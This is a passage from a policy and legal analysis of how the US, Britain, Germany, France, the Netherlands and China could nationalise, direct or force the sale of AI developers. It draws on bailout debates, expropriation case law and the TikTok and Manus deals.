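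The running costs are a bigger problem for the proposal. Schneier and Sanders put the federal research budget at $200 billion a year and call frontier AI a gap in it. Anthropic's computing commitments, spread over ten years, would come to $80 billion a year, or two-fifths of that budget. Schneier and Sanders would end the race to train ever larger models, which could save a great deal, but a laboratory that spent much less than its private rivals would probably fall behind them. The computing utility would also start with few computers, since the companies rent most of theirs. Civil service pay seems an unnecessary disadvantage, because private contractors run nearly all the Energy Department's national laboratories and can pay scientists more than the civil service does.

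### Who would a rescue reward?

Wheeler's judgment defines moral hazard as the risk that companies will gamble because they expect the government to lend to them if they fail. Campaigners on the left and right have already objected to an AI bailout on these grounds, though nobody has formally proposed one. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, urged Democrats to refuse the industry a bailout. The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) asked the party in November to rule out public money in all circumstances. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, wants policymakers to prepare now to resist the industry's demands. On the right, Horowitz (2026), in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, compares the debt behind new data centres with the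 "too big to fail" rescues of 2008, and Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objects that government stakes would concentrate power in Washington.

Much of the suspicion dates from November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested the government might "backstop" the financing of AI infrastructure. *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a campaign letter from The People United, quotes the word as evidence that the industry wants a rescue. Friar withdrew the remark within a day, and Sam Altman said OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, saying that if one leading developer failed, others would take its place. Later that month he warned that a reversal in AI investment could cause a recession, and said the country could not "afford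 to go backwards".

Sacks's first argument is a good reason to let a single company fail. The 2008 rescues were meant to stop one failure from spreading, but OpenAI's customers could switch to another model within days. His second argument concerns the whole industry, where a promise never to intervene would be hard to keep. The House of Representatives voted down the Troubled Asset Relief Program on 29 September 2008 and passed it four days later, after share prices had plunged. British policy avoided such promises. Eddie George, then governor of the Bank of England, said in a 1993 lecture quoted in the High Court judgment that no bank should expect support as a matter of course, and that the Bank deliberately kept its decisions unpredictable.

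The terms of a rescue matter more than whether officials call it a bailout. Schneier and Sanders's plan largely answers the moral hazard objection for shareholders, because they would lose everything, as they did at Northern Rock. The objection is harder to answer for lenders. AIG's shareholders lost most of their company, but the government used AIG's assets to pay the banks on the other side of its trades in full. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had borrowed cheaply for years because lenders assumed that the government stood behind them, and in 2008 the lenders were proved right. If the Treasury took over a bankrupt AI developer and paid all its data centre debts, lenders would again learn to expect government backing. GM's bondholders, who ended up with a tenth of the new company, had much more reason to be careful next time.

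## How would a takeover work in Britain, continental Europe and China?

Britain was able to leave Northern Rock's shareholders with nothing because Parliament can dictate how a valuer calculates compensation. The US Congress cannot do that, and most continental European legislatures have powers somewhere in between.

| | Who can order a takeover | What the state must pay | AI developers it could reach |
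|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Parliament, or a minister acting under an Act | An amount reasonably related to the property's value | Google DeepMind |
| Germany | The federal or a state parliament | Compensation that balances the interests of the public and the owners | Smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha |
| France | Parliament | Just compensation, paid in advance | Mistral |
| Netherlands | Parliament, though a minister can freeze a company's business under a 1952 law | Full compensation for expropriation | None at the frontier, but ASML, which supplies chipmakers |
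| China | The state, under the Communist Party's leadership | Compensation set by law, with no independent court to enforce it | DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance |

### Parliament's freedom in Britain

No British court can strike down an Act of Parliament, even one that takes property without payment. In 1942 British forces blew up oil installations in Burma to keep them from the Japanese army. In 1964 the House of Lords ruled in *Burmah Oil v Lord Advocate* that the government owed the owner compensation. Parliament cancelled the debt the following year with a retrospective Act.

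British ministers need authority from an Act, as American presidents do. The widest standing power is in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make emergency regulations to requisition or confiscate property, with or without compensation. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. A minister could use them to secure a data centre during an attack, but would need a new Act to run an AI company for years.

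The main restraint on Parliament is the European Convention on Human Rights. If an Act breaches the Convention, a British judge can declare this but must still apply the Act. The owner of a nationalised company can then go to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which can order the state to pay.

The European Court of Human Rights' leading judgment on nationalisation is *Case of Lithgow and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1986). In 1977 Britain nationalised 31 companies, mostly shipbuilders. It paid for their shares at their average value over the six months to 28 February 1974, the day of the election that brought the Labour Party to power. For unlisted companies, valuers had to estimate what the shares would have fetched on the stock exchange in that period. The owners got nothing for growth or inflation over the three years before the takeover, and no premium for giving up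 control. The Conservatives, who returned to office in 1979, called the terms "grossly unfair" to some companies but kept them because many people had since sold shares at prices that reflected the terms.

The Strasbourg court found no breach. It held that a state must normally pay an amount "reasonably related" to the property's value, but that aims such as economic reform can justify paying less than full market price. It would accept Parliament's choice unless it was "manifestly without reasonable foundation". The court thought it reasonable to value the shares as of a date before the prospect of nationalisation could distort their price, and pointed out that fixing the date would also have protected the owners if prices had fallen.

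Under the same formula, the owners of an AI developer whose value rose tenfold between the valuation period and the takeover would receive a tenth of what they lost. They could argue that this payment was not reasonably related to the company's value. The judges had also noted that government aid might have caused some of the shipbuilders' growth, which would be hard to say of Google DeepMind.

Foreign owners have further protection because the Convention requires states to respect the general principles of international law when they take property. The court held that these principles protect only foreigners. It reasoned that foreigners usually have no vote in the country that takes their property, and that a state may have good reason to ask its own nationals to bear a greater burden.

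### Forcing a sale

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or undo a purchase that threatens national security. Anyone buying more than a quarter of a company in one of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, must tell the government first. The Act also covers purchases of assets, including valuable information and techniques, so ministers could review a sale of model weights.

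Ministers can order an owner to sell a company without the state buying it. They ordered L1T FM Holdings, whose ultimate owners included Russian nationals, to sell Upp, a British broadband company it had bought. L1T sold Upp to Virgin Media O2 in September 2023, then argued that it had received a poor price because buyers knew it had to sell, as Solicitors Journal's *L1T FM Holdings v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* explains. The Court of Appeal confirmed in *L1T FM Holdings* (2025) that the Convention does not guarantee full compensation in all circumstances. The owners received only the proceeds of the sale. The American law on TikTok also put the cost of a forced sale on the seller.

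### British Steel: directed, then owned

In April 2025 ministers feared that British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, was about to shut the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, the last in the country. The government recalled Parliament from its Easter break, and the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* (2025) became law in a single day. The Act let a minister direct a steel company in England to use particular assets in a particular way, and let the government take control of those assets if the company disobeyed. American Legal Blogger's *UK passes emergency legislation to authorize public interest directions* (2025) stressed that the Act contained no power to buy the company and did not transfer ownership.

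Jingye therefore still owned a company whose furnaces it could not close. Because the company was losing money, the arrangement had cost the public £555 million by July 2026, according to Manx Radio's *British Steel taken into public ownership*. Ministers failed to agree a sale with Jingye, and in May 2026 they introduced a bill to take the company over.

Business Secretary Peter Kyle told MPs that he had modelled the bill on the Banking Act 2009, the permanent successor to the law used to nationalise Northern Rock. Hansard's record of the debate, *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill* (2026), shows that the bill's breadth worried the former attorney general Jeremy Wright. He asked whether ministers could nationalise a company with only 1% of its operations in steel, and pointed out that the public interest test was "not limited to" the grounds the bill listed. Kyle answered that the test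 was high and ministers would use the power only in extraordinary circumstances. An AI bill drafted the same way would raise a bigger problem, because far more companies develop or use AI than make steel.

Hansard's *2nd Allocated Day* (2026) records that MPs voted down, by 287 to 157, a proposal to limit compensation and financial support to £500 million unless the Commons approved more. Industry minister Chris McDonald argued that limits would stop the government reacting quickly, and that ministers should not interfere with an independent valuation. The House of Lords won some concessions, so ministers must consider the likely cost before using the main powers and need both Houses' approval to extend them, for up to two years at a time. Eurometal's *UK nationalisation bill heads for final Commons consideration* adds that the valuation must properly reflect the company's environmental,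 pension and safety liabilities.

The bill became law on 15 July 2026, and the state owned British Steel by the next day. Ministers acted outside working hours and apologised for bringing the regulations into force before laying them before Parliament. The Act allowed them to take either a company's shares or its property, rights and liabilities. UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026 Work packageable things* lists two sets of regulations, both about a property transfer, so ministers apparently took the business and left Jingye with its shares in the old company. A state that wanted an AI developer's models without its computing contracts might also prefer a property transfer.

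The British government planned to appoint a valuer for British Steel in the autumn, and a minister told MPs that compensation "could be nil" (Hansard's *British Steel* (2026)). Jingye, the steelmaker's Chinese owner, had bought the company in 2020 for about £53 million, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese owner of British Steel seeks compensation after state takeover* (2026), and had opened consultations under an investment treaty before the takeover. Jingye says it then invested heavily, and in July it complained that Britain was offering "virtually zero" (Global Times' *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026)). It repeated its demand for compensation in late August (Arnoldi's *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment* (2026)).

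A nil valuation is plausible for a loss-making steelworks on contaminated land, but it would be very hard to defend for an AI developer that investors wanted to buy.

### Google DeepMind

Britain has more reason than most countries to consider taking over an AI laboratory, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. When Washington's export-control letter led Anthropic to switch off its newest models in June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, conclude from this that access to the best models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw. They argue that most countries can control how they run AI models but cannot train frontier models as fast as the leaders do.

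Existing British law gives ministers no way to acquire DeepMind. Google bought it in 2014, and the 2021 Act covers only deals completed since November 2020. Ministers could intervene if Alphabet sold DeepMind or its technology to another buyer. Britain launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to invest in domestic AI start-ups, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but that sum would not buy much of a leading laboratory.

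Parliament could pass an Act that transferred the shares of DeepMind's British company to the state. But the company earns its income by doing research for other Alphabet companies, so American parts of the group may own much of what its researchers produce, including the model weights. An Act could also transfer copies of the weights held in Britain, though Google would still have its own copies.

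DeepMind has no share price of its own, so the valuers could start with the 1977 method and estimate what investors would have paid for its shares if it had been listed before anybody proposed the takeover. Alphabet would object that DeepMind is worth much more to Google than this estimate would show, because its only customer is also its owner.

### Germany: two kinds of expropriation

Article 14 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, allows expropriation only for the public good and only under a statute that sets the type and amount of compensation. The amount must fairly balance the interests of the public and the owners, who can contest it in court. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted in 1968 that compensation can be less than market value.

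Article 15 goes further by letting parliament move land, natural resources and "means of production" into public ownership for socialisation, meaning that the public would run them for common benefit. It also requires compensation. No German legislature had ever used it when, in September 2021, more than a million people in Berlin voted for the city to take over the homes of companies that owned more than 3,000 flats there, roughly 240,000 flats in total. The vote was not binding. Most members of an expert commission concluded in 2023 that Article 15 allowed the plan and that the city could pay less than market value, but the city government did not carry it out. The campaigners then began drafting their own bill for a second referendum.

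The Berlin plan depended on the word "land", which plainly covers housing. It is less clear whether an AI developer would count as "means of production", because German lawyers disagree about whether the term covers only plant that makes goods or any kind of business, such as a bank. The question matters little in practice at present because Germany has no frontier developer. In 2024 Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, once the country's main hope, stopped trying to compete with the largest models.

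When Germany urgently needed control of energy companies in 2022, it used neither article. That September it put the German subsidiaries of Rosneft, the Russian oil company, under the trusteeship of the Federal Network Agency, which regulates energy and telecoms. Rosneft owned most of the refinery at Schwedt, which supplies much of Berlin's fuel. It kept its shares, but the agency took over the voting rights and could replace the managers. The Federal Administrative Court upheld this in March 2023, and the government renewed the trusteeship every few months for years. The trusteeship resembles American conservatorship, except that the company was not failing. The law behind it protects energy supplies, so a trusteeship over an AI company would need a new statute.

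The German state took over Uniper, a gas importer that lost billions when Russia cut its deliveries, by agreement. In December 2022 it bought new shares at €1.70 each and the shares held by Uniper's Finnish parent, Fortum, at the same price, which brought its stake to about 99%. Uniper's shareholders voted for the rescue because the alternative was probably bankruptcy.

### France and Mistral

France's constitutional texts protect private property but also require some businesses to be publicly owned. Under the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, property is an inviolable and sacred right, and the state may take it only for a clear public necessity and with "just and prior" compensation. The preamble to the 1946 constitution provides that any business that becomes a national public service or a de facto monopoly must become public property.

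On 16 January 1982 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, ruled on François Mitterrand's plan to nationalise five industrial groups and dozens of banks. It accepted the nationalisations in principle, holding that Parliament could judge whether they were necessary unless it made an obvious error. But it rejected the compensation formula, which relied partly on average share prices from 1978 to 1980. Among other faults, the formula made no proper allowance for inflation and denied the owners their 1981 dividends. The Council required the shares to be valued at the moment of transfer, ignoring any effect of the nationalisation plans on their price. Parliament passed a more generous version within weeks, and the Council approved it.

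The French rule on when a company is valued is much more favourable to owners than the one the Strasbourg court accepted in *Lithgow*, and it matters most for companies that grow fast. If France nationalised the Paris AI developer Mistral, it could not use a price from several years earlier. In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral at a valuation of €11.7 billion, so France would probably have to pay many billions of euros.

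France could afford to buy Mistral much more easily than the United States could afford to buy Anthropic, but the purpose of the purchase would be harder to explain. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so anyone can already run those models. The state would be paying mainly for the team, the unpublished models and the customer contracts. A government would also find it hard to call Mistral a monopoly, because it competes with much larger American companies, though the Council's ruling would let Parliament rely on other reasons.

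The French state already has cheaper ways to influence Mistral than nationalising it. The state investment bank, Bpifrance, is a shareholder. The economy minister can also block a foreign takeover, because French investment rules list AI among the critical technologies.

### What EU law adds

The European Union has no general power to nationalise a company. The AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but not take ownership of the model or the developer.

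Article 345 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union leaves the choice between public and private ownership to the member states, so EU law would not stop France from nationalising Mistral. But a state that owns a company has to follow the same competition rules as a private owner. It also needs the European Commission's approval for state aid, meaning support on terms that a private investor would refuse. The Commission approved Germany's rescue of Uniper on condition that Germany cut its stake to no more than 25% plus one share by the end of 2028.

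EU law is stricter about golden shares, because a veto can discourage investors from other member states and so restrict the free movement of capital. In 2002 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled against a special share that France held in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. Investors needed the minister's approval before their holdings passed certain thresholds, and they had no way of knowing on what grounds the minister might refuse. On the same day the court upheld Belgium's special shares in two gas companies. Belgium's minister could oppose the companies' decisions only after they were made, and had to do so within a short deadline and give reasons connected with energy supply. The companies could challenge the minister's objection in court.

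Under these rules, a special share in Mistral would have a good chance of being lawful if it let a French minister block the sale of unpublished model weights outside the EU, set a deadline for the minister's decision and allowed an appeal. A share that gave the minister a general right to approve new shareholders would probably not be lawful.

### The Netherlands and Nexperia

The Dutch government's intervention at Nexperia in 2025 showed how far a minister can go without acquiring a company, and how the owner's home country can respond. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, is owned by the Chinese company Wingtech and makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. On 30 September 2025 the economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order to stop its technology and production from leaving Europe. He used the Goods Availability Act of 1952, a Cold War law that no minister had used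 in this way before. For up to a year the company could not move assets, intellectual property or staff without permission, though its factories could keep operating normally.

A separate case began when Nexperia's managers complained to the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes inside companies. In October the chamber suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng. It appointed a temporary director and moved Wingtech's voting rights to an independent trustee, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech's Shares Fall After Chinese Firm Loses Dutch Court Case*.

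The court's reasons concerned mismanagement and did not depend on national security. In February 2026, it found valid reasons to doubt how Nexperia had been run, including the handling of a conflict of interest, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*. It ordered an investigation and kept all its measures in place. Wingtech thus still owned the company but could not direct it, because the court had taken away its votes. Any large Dutch company could face the same procedure, but it requires evidence of serious misconduct, so a government could not rely on it simply because it disliked an AI developer's safety policy.

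China answered the minister's order within days by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package most of the company's chips. Car factories in Europe and Japan began to run short of chips. Beijing relaxed the ban in November, and Karremans suspended the order on the 19th. The court's measures stayed in place and the dispute continued. China Daily (2026) reported in February that Wingtech had promised to use every legal means to regain full control. In May, Nexperia (2026) was still describing its efforts to restore supplies.

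The 1952 Act covers goods, so it applies more readily to chips than to model weights. Its most important possible target in the AI industry is ASML, which has invested in Mistral and is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government already decides which of those machines ASML may export, and has not needed to take control of the company.

### China: one per cent and a board seat

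Since 2004 China's constitution has allowed the state to expropriate private property in the public interest, under law and with compensation. It also establishes the leadership of the Communist Party, and the courts are subordinate to the Party, so an owner who thinks the compensation is too low cannot appeal to an independent judge. When the state took over almost all private industry in 1956, it paid the former owners 5% a year on its own valuation of their capital, and stopped paying in 1966.

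The Chinese government can now usually direct a technology company without nationalising it. One way it does so is through a special management share, a holding of about 1% that carries unusual rights. In April 2021 an investor linked to China's internet regulator bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. ByteDance has said that the stake was necessary for a Chinese news licence and does not affect its business abroad. State investors have taken similar holdings in subsidiaries of Alibaba and of the video company Kuaishou.

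These shares resemble the American government's golden share in U.S. Steel, which also lets the government appoint one director. But U.S. Steel could have avoided the golden share by abandoning its sale, whereas a Chinese platform cannot operate at home without licences from the regulator whose fund is buying the share. ByteDance also develops Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots, so the state already has a formal position in a major AI developer's corporate group.

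State investment funds are another route. Among Chinese AI firms that had raised venture capital from both the government and private investors, the government invested first in 71% of cases, according to a study cited by the Congressional Research Service. Its investments often carry some decision-making rights. The American government, by contrast, has so far discussed taking shares in AI laboratories only after private investors made them very valuable.

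The Party also works inside companies. Its rules call for a branch wherever there are three or more members, and Chinese company law requires companies to provide the conditions for Party activities. In state-owned companies, the Party committee considers major decisions before the board does, but committees in private companies have no general right to do so. ByteDance set up a committee in 2017, but outsiders can rarely tell whether such a committee changes a company's decisions or mainly organises meetings and study sessions.

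### What this means for DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek grew with funding from High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, raised its early money largely from private investors, including Alibaba. From their shareholders alone, an observer in those years would have concluded that the state had little influence over either company.

Chinese officials have power over AI companies that does not depend on owning shares. A chatbot offered to the Chinese public needs a security assessment and registration before launch. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation to cooperate with intelligence work. Officials also apply much of their pressure less formally. In early 2025 they reportedly advised leading AI entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock-market listing of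 Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start, after its founder Jack Ma had criticised them. Ma later gave up control of Ant, although the state did not take his shares.

Informal direction costs a government much less than ownership. Britain spent £555 million keeping British Steel running before it owned the company and faces a claim for compensation, whereas Beijing spent nothing on Ant and faces no such claim. Chinese officials give founders advice that it would be unwise to ignore, and there is often no written order to challenge. The same is true of the White House's voluntary arrangement for clearing new AI models, although an American company that refuses to cooperate can still sue if officials retaliate, as Anthropic did.

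A state that controls a company without owning it depends on managers who guess what officials want, and who may hide problems or avoid risks that the government would have accepted. Ownership has a similar weakness if the state cannot follow the engineers' work, but an owner can at least replace the managers openly and read the accounts.

Open publication of model weights limits both methods. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its full weights by 27 July. If Beijing nationalised Moonshot after such a release, it would get the team and the next model, but it could not recall the copies of K3 already downloaded. To keep a model in China, officials would have to tell the company not to publish the weights, which they could do without owning any shares.

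## What limits a takeover when owners, staff and computers are abroad?

A government can seize only what its officials and courts can reach. The Chinese government can tell Moonshot not to publish a model, but it cannot send police to collect a copy from a server in California. The Permanent Court of International Justice, which settled disputes between states before the Second World War, ruled in the *Lotus* case (1927) that a state may not use its power in another state's territory without permission.

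Suppose an AI company has a Delaware charter, a head office in San Francisco and a British subsidiary that runs a research office in London. The company owns data centres in Texas, Norway and Abu Dhabi through local subsidiaries, and an Abu Dhabi state fund holds 10% of its shares.

| Government | What it could take | What it could not reach |
|---|---|---|
| United States | All the shares, including the fund's, and so control of the whole group | Buildings and computers abroad, if the local government objected |
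| Britain | The British subsidiary, its offices and any weights stored in Britain | The parent company and copies of the weights elsewhere |
| Norway | The Norwegian data centre | The weights, if the company had encrypted them or deleted them remotely |
| United Arab Emirates | The Abu Dhabi data centre | Any shares beyond the 10% its fund already owns |

The United States could take all the shares because a Delaware company's shares count as located in Delaware, wherever their holders live.

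Foreign courts may well accept the change of owner when a state nationalises a company by taking its shares. In 1983 Spain nationalised the Rumasa group this way. The former owners had moved a sherry business's trade marks to a company in Jersey, and the business, now controlled by the Spanish state, sued in England to get them back. In *Williams & Humbert v W & H Trade Marks* (1986), the House of Lords let it sue, because Spain had completed its seizure at home and the business was only claiming its own rights.

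A decree that directly claims property abroad is much less likely to work. After the 1958 revolution, Iraq confiscated the dead king's property, including money and shares held by a New York bank. In *Republic of Iraq v. First National City Bank* (1965), a US federal appeals court refused to award them to Iraq.

Governments can also reach property abroad by giving orders to people and companies within their borders. In the 1980s a federal court in Florida fined a Canadian bank $25,000 a day until it produced records from the Cayman Islands, although Cayman law restricted their disclosure. An American judge could order our company's executives to copy the weights back from Norway and delete the originals, and Norway would have to act within hours to stop them. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier models, so most governments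 would find few computers to seize.

### What a state owes foreign owners

International law lets a state expropriate foreigners' property if it does so for a public purpose, without discrimination, through a fair procedure and with compensation. Governments have argued mostly about the compensation. After Mexico took American-owned farmland, the US secretary of state, Cordell Hull, told it in 1938 that it owed "prompt, adequate and effective" payment. Mexico replied that international law did not require immediate payment for land taken in a general reform.

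In 1962 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1803, which called for "appropriate compensation" for nationalised property under both national and international law. The United States voted for it. Resolution 3281 of 1974 dropped international law from the compensation clause and let the state that took the property decide which circumstances were relevant in setting compensation. The United States, Britain and four other Western countries voted against it. Neither resolution is binding. In a 1977 arbitration over Libya's seizure of American oil interests, the arbitrator treated the 1962 text as a statement of existing law because both rich and poor countries had supported it. He rejected the 1974 text because it lacked such agreement.

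A state that takes property illegally may have to pay much more than it would for a lawful expropriation, when it normally owes only the property's value at the time of the taking, plus interest. In 1922 Poland took over a nitrate factory at Chorzów from its German owners, although a treaty protected it. In *Factory at Chorzów* (1928), the Permanent Court held that compensation for an illegal taking must "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act". The owners should get the factory back or, if that was impossible, its value, plus damages for any further loss.

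This distinction could be very expensive for a state that seized a fast-growing AI company. If the company was worth $10 billion at the takeover and would have been worth $30 billion by the time of the judgment, the state would owe $10 billion plus interest for a lawful taking but might owe $30 billion for an unlawful one. In *ADC v. Hungary* (2006), a case about terminals at Budapest airport, arbitrators used the later value because the taking was unlawful and the investment had since risen in value.

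### How an investor brings a claim

More than 2,000 investment treaties are in force, and most adopt something close to Hull's formula. The treaties cover direct expropriation, in which the state takes ownership, and indirect expropriation, in which its measures have much the same effect while the owner keeps title. In *Metalclad v. Mexico* (2000), an American company won about $16.7 million after a town refused a permit for a waste site that federal officials had approved.

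Recent American treaties use the same three factors as the *Penn Central* test to determine indirect expropriation, and provide that non-discriminatory safety rules will rarely count as such. A licensing law for all frontier models would therefore probably survive a claim, but an order that closed only one foreign-owned laboratory would be harder to defend.

The investor writes to the government, usually waits about six months while they try to settle, and then starts an arbitration, often at the World Bank's investment dispute centre in Washington. It can do this without its own government's help. Each side normally picks one arbitrator, and they agree on a third or let an institution choose. Courts in more than 150 countries must treat the centre's awards as final judgments, but much state property, such as embassies, cannot be seized to pay them.

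The arbitration over the Russian oil company Yukos shows that a government can break these rules even if it calls a seizure a tax. Russia billed the company more than $20 billion in taxes and fines and auctioned its main oil business, which ended up with state-owned Rosneft. In 2014 arbitrators ruled that this was equivalent to expropriation and awarded the main shareholders $50 billion. Russia refused to pay, and the shareholders have spent more than a decade pursuing its property in other countries' courts. Senator Sanders's tax, payable in shares, would differ because it would apply openly to a whole industry, but foreign investors protected by a treaty could still challenge it.

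Few of the leading laboratories' foreign investors could bring a claim against the United States under a treaty. Singapore's funds could use their country's free trade agreement, but no treaty gives investors from Abu Dhabi, Qatar or Japan that right. They would have to rely on the Takings Clause, which the Supreme Court applied to a foreign company's property in *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931).

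Some treaties protect foreign investors less than they seem to. The 1986 treaty between Britain and China, the obvious basis for Jingye's claim over British Steel, promises compensation at the "real value" of an investment but lets investors go to arbitration only over the amount.

### Which government may complain

Without a treaty, a foreign investor depends on its own government to take up the case, and that government may have no right to do so. Barcelona Traction, a company chartered in Canada, supplied electricity in Catalonia. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, and its business passed to a Spanish company. Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders, who it said held 88% of the shares.

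In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice ruled by 15 votes to 1 that Belgium could not sue Spain on behalf of the company's shareholders. Spain had allegedly injured the company itself, so the right to bring a claim belonged to Canada, where the company was incorporated. Canada had stopped pursuing the dispute years earlier. The court would have allowed Belgium's claim if Spain had infringed the shareholders' own rights, such as their right to vote, or if the company had ceased to exist. The American appeal court that rejected the AIG shareholders' claim also reasoned that the company was the injured party.

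If Congress took our example company's assets, only the American government would be entitled to complain under this rule. If Congress took the shares, the Abu Dhabi fund would lose its own property, so the United Arab Emirates could complain on the fund's behalf. Investment treaties avoid the problem by counting shares as investments and letting shareholders bring claims themselves.

American courts are also reluctant to undo a seizure abroad. In August 1960 Cuba nationalised an American-controlled sugar company. A New York broker who had already agreed to buy a cargo of sugar signed a new contract with the Cuban government so that the ship could leave, but paid the old company's receiver instead. Cuba's national bank sued for the money. In *Banco Nacional de Cuba v. Sabbatino* (1964), the Supreme Court applied the act of state doctrine, ruling that without a treaty or other clear agreement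 on the law, American courts would not question a recognised government's seizure of property in its own territory.

Congress reacted within months by telling courts to decide such cases when the seizure broke international law. Courts have generally applied the statute only to property that reaches the United States. If Abu Dhabi seized model weights from the data centre there and a buyer brought a copy to Texas, the developer could probably sue for it. If the buyer ran the copy in Abu Dhabi, an American court would be much less likely to help.

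### How the United States forced the sale of TikTok

A state can avoid many of these problems by forcing a foreign owner to sell. Under the 2024 US law on TikTok, if ByteDance did not sell the app by 19 January 2025, app stores and hosting companies that kept supplying it would face fines of up to $5,000 per user. Because the law targeted American companies, the United States could enforce it without control over anything in China.

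In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline. The justices assumed that it affected free speech but found it justified, because China could make ByteDance hand over data on 170 million Americans. TikTok went offline for some hours. President Trump took office the next day and told officials not to enforce the law. He extended this pause repeatedly, although the law allowed only one extension of up to 90 days. The last pause, of 120 days, ended on 23 January 2026, Search Engine Journal reported.

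The sale closed on 22 January. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, each took 15% of the new American company (Caixin Global, 2026). ByteDance kept 19.9%, and a board of seven oversees the business, according to SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026). ByteDance's stake is just under 20% because the 2024 law treats a company as foreign-controlled if an owner from an adversary country holds at least that much. China also had influence over the terms because it had restricted exports of recommendation algorithms in 2020.

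The TikTok law would not easily cover an AI laboratory. It applies only to apps that let users view one another's posts, which most chatbots do not, and only to owners from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The foreign-investment law is broader, and in 2020 it led a Chinese company, Kunlun, to sell the dating app Grindr. But it generally does not cover small passive stakes like those of the Gulf funds, so Congress would need to pass a new Act to make the funds sell.

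Such an Act would be easy to enforce against investors in Anthropic, because the shares are American property and trade on Nasdaq. Selling them gradually on the exchange might also bring close to the market price, whereas OpenAI's investors would have to find private buyers before a deadline. But the Act would not give the government control, because these investors do not run either company. If Congress used the same method against DeepSeek, it could drive the app out of the American market, but not the published weights.

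### How China reversed the sale of Manus

In 2026 China forced the American company Meta to give up Butterfly Effect, an AI business that had already left China. Butterfly Effect was founded in Beijing and launched the AI agent Manus in March 2025. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and in December Meta bought it for more than $2 billion.

OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that on 27 April 2026 China's main planning agency prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and told the parties to withdraw from it, in a one-line statement that did not name Meta. *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), by the law firm O'Melveny, says this was the first time China had ordered a completed deal reversed under its 2021 rules on foreign investment. Officials had also considered export and data controls, but those gave them no power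 to undo a change of owner. Competition law would have required evidence and published reasons.

The 2021 rules cover foreign investment in China, but Manus was in Singapore by then. Zhou (2026) explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that regulators look at where a company's technology, staff and data come from, as well as where its parent company is registered. O'Melveny notes that the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company, which suggests the same approach. This is a broad reading of rules about investment in China, but the parties complied.

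Chinese officials had no authority over company records in Singapore or Meta's servers in the United States, but Manus's founders were in China. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* reports that the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, had been unable to leave the country since March. Meta also had a lot to lose, because it earned more than $18 billion from advertisers based in China in 2024. The United States and China have no investment treaty, so Meta could not demand arbitration as an American investor.

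*Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta had put up a data barrier between itself and Manus by June. Tencent and other early investors then bought the company back. A person close to the deal told Lianhe Zaobao that Meta got its money back and that Chinese capital now dominates the ownership (*Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*, 2026). In October Manus raised more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion, or about $3.5 billion without the new money, which is roughly $1.5 billion more than Meta had paid. Its annualised revenue had risen from $100 million to about $500 million after Meta bought it, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). Meta therefore lost the increase in value, and the Chinese state neither bought shares nor paid compensation.

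Beijing then gave itself clearer powers through rules, in force since 1 July 2026, that forbid companies to transfer restricted technology by posting engineers abroad, training foreign staff or giving remote guidance. The Jerusalem Post describes the rules as the first comprehensive legal basis for undoing completed deals overseas. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, write that officials can order investors to dispose of shares and fine them up to 10% of the investment. They advise AI companies to check whether foreign colleagues can open model parameters stored in China.

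### Keeping engineers at home

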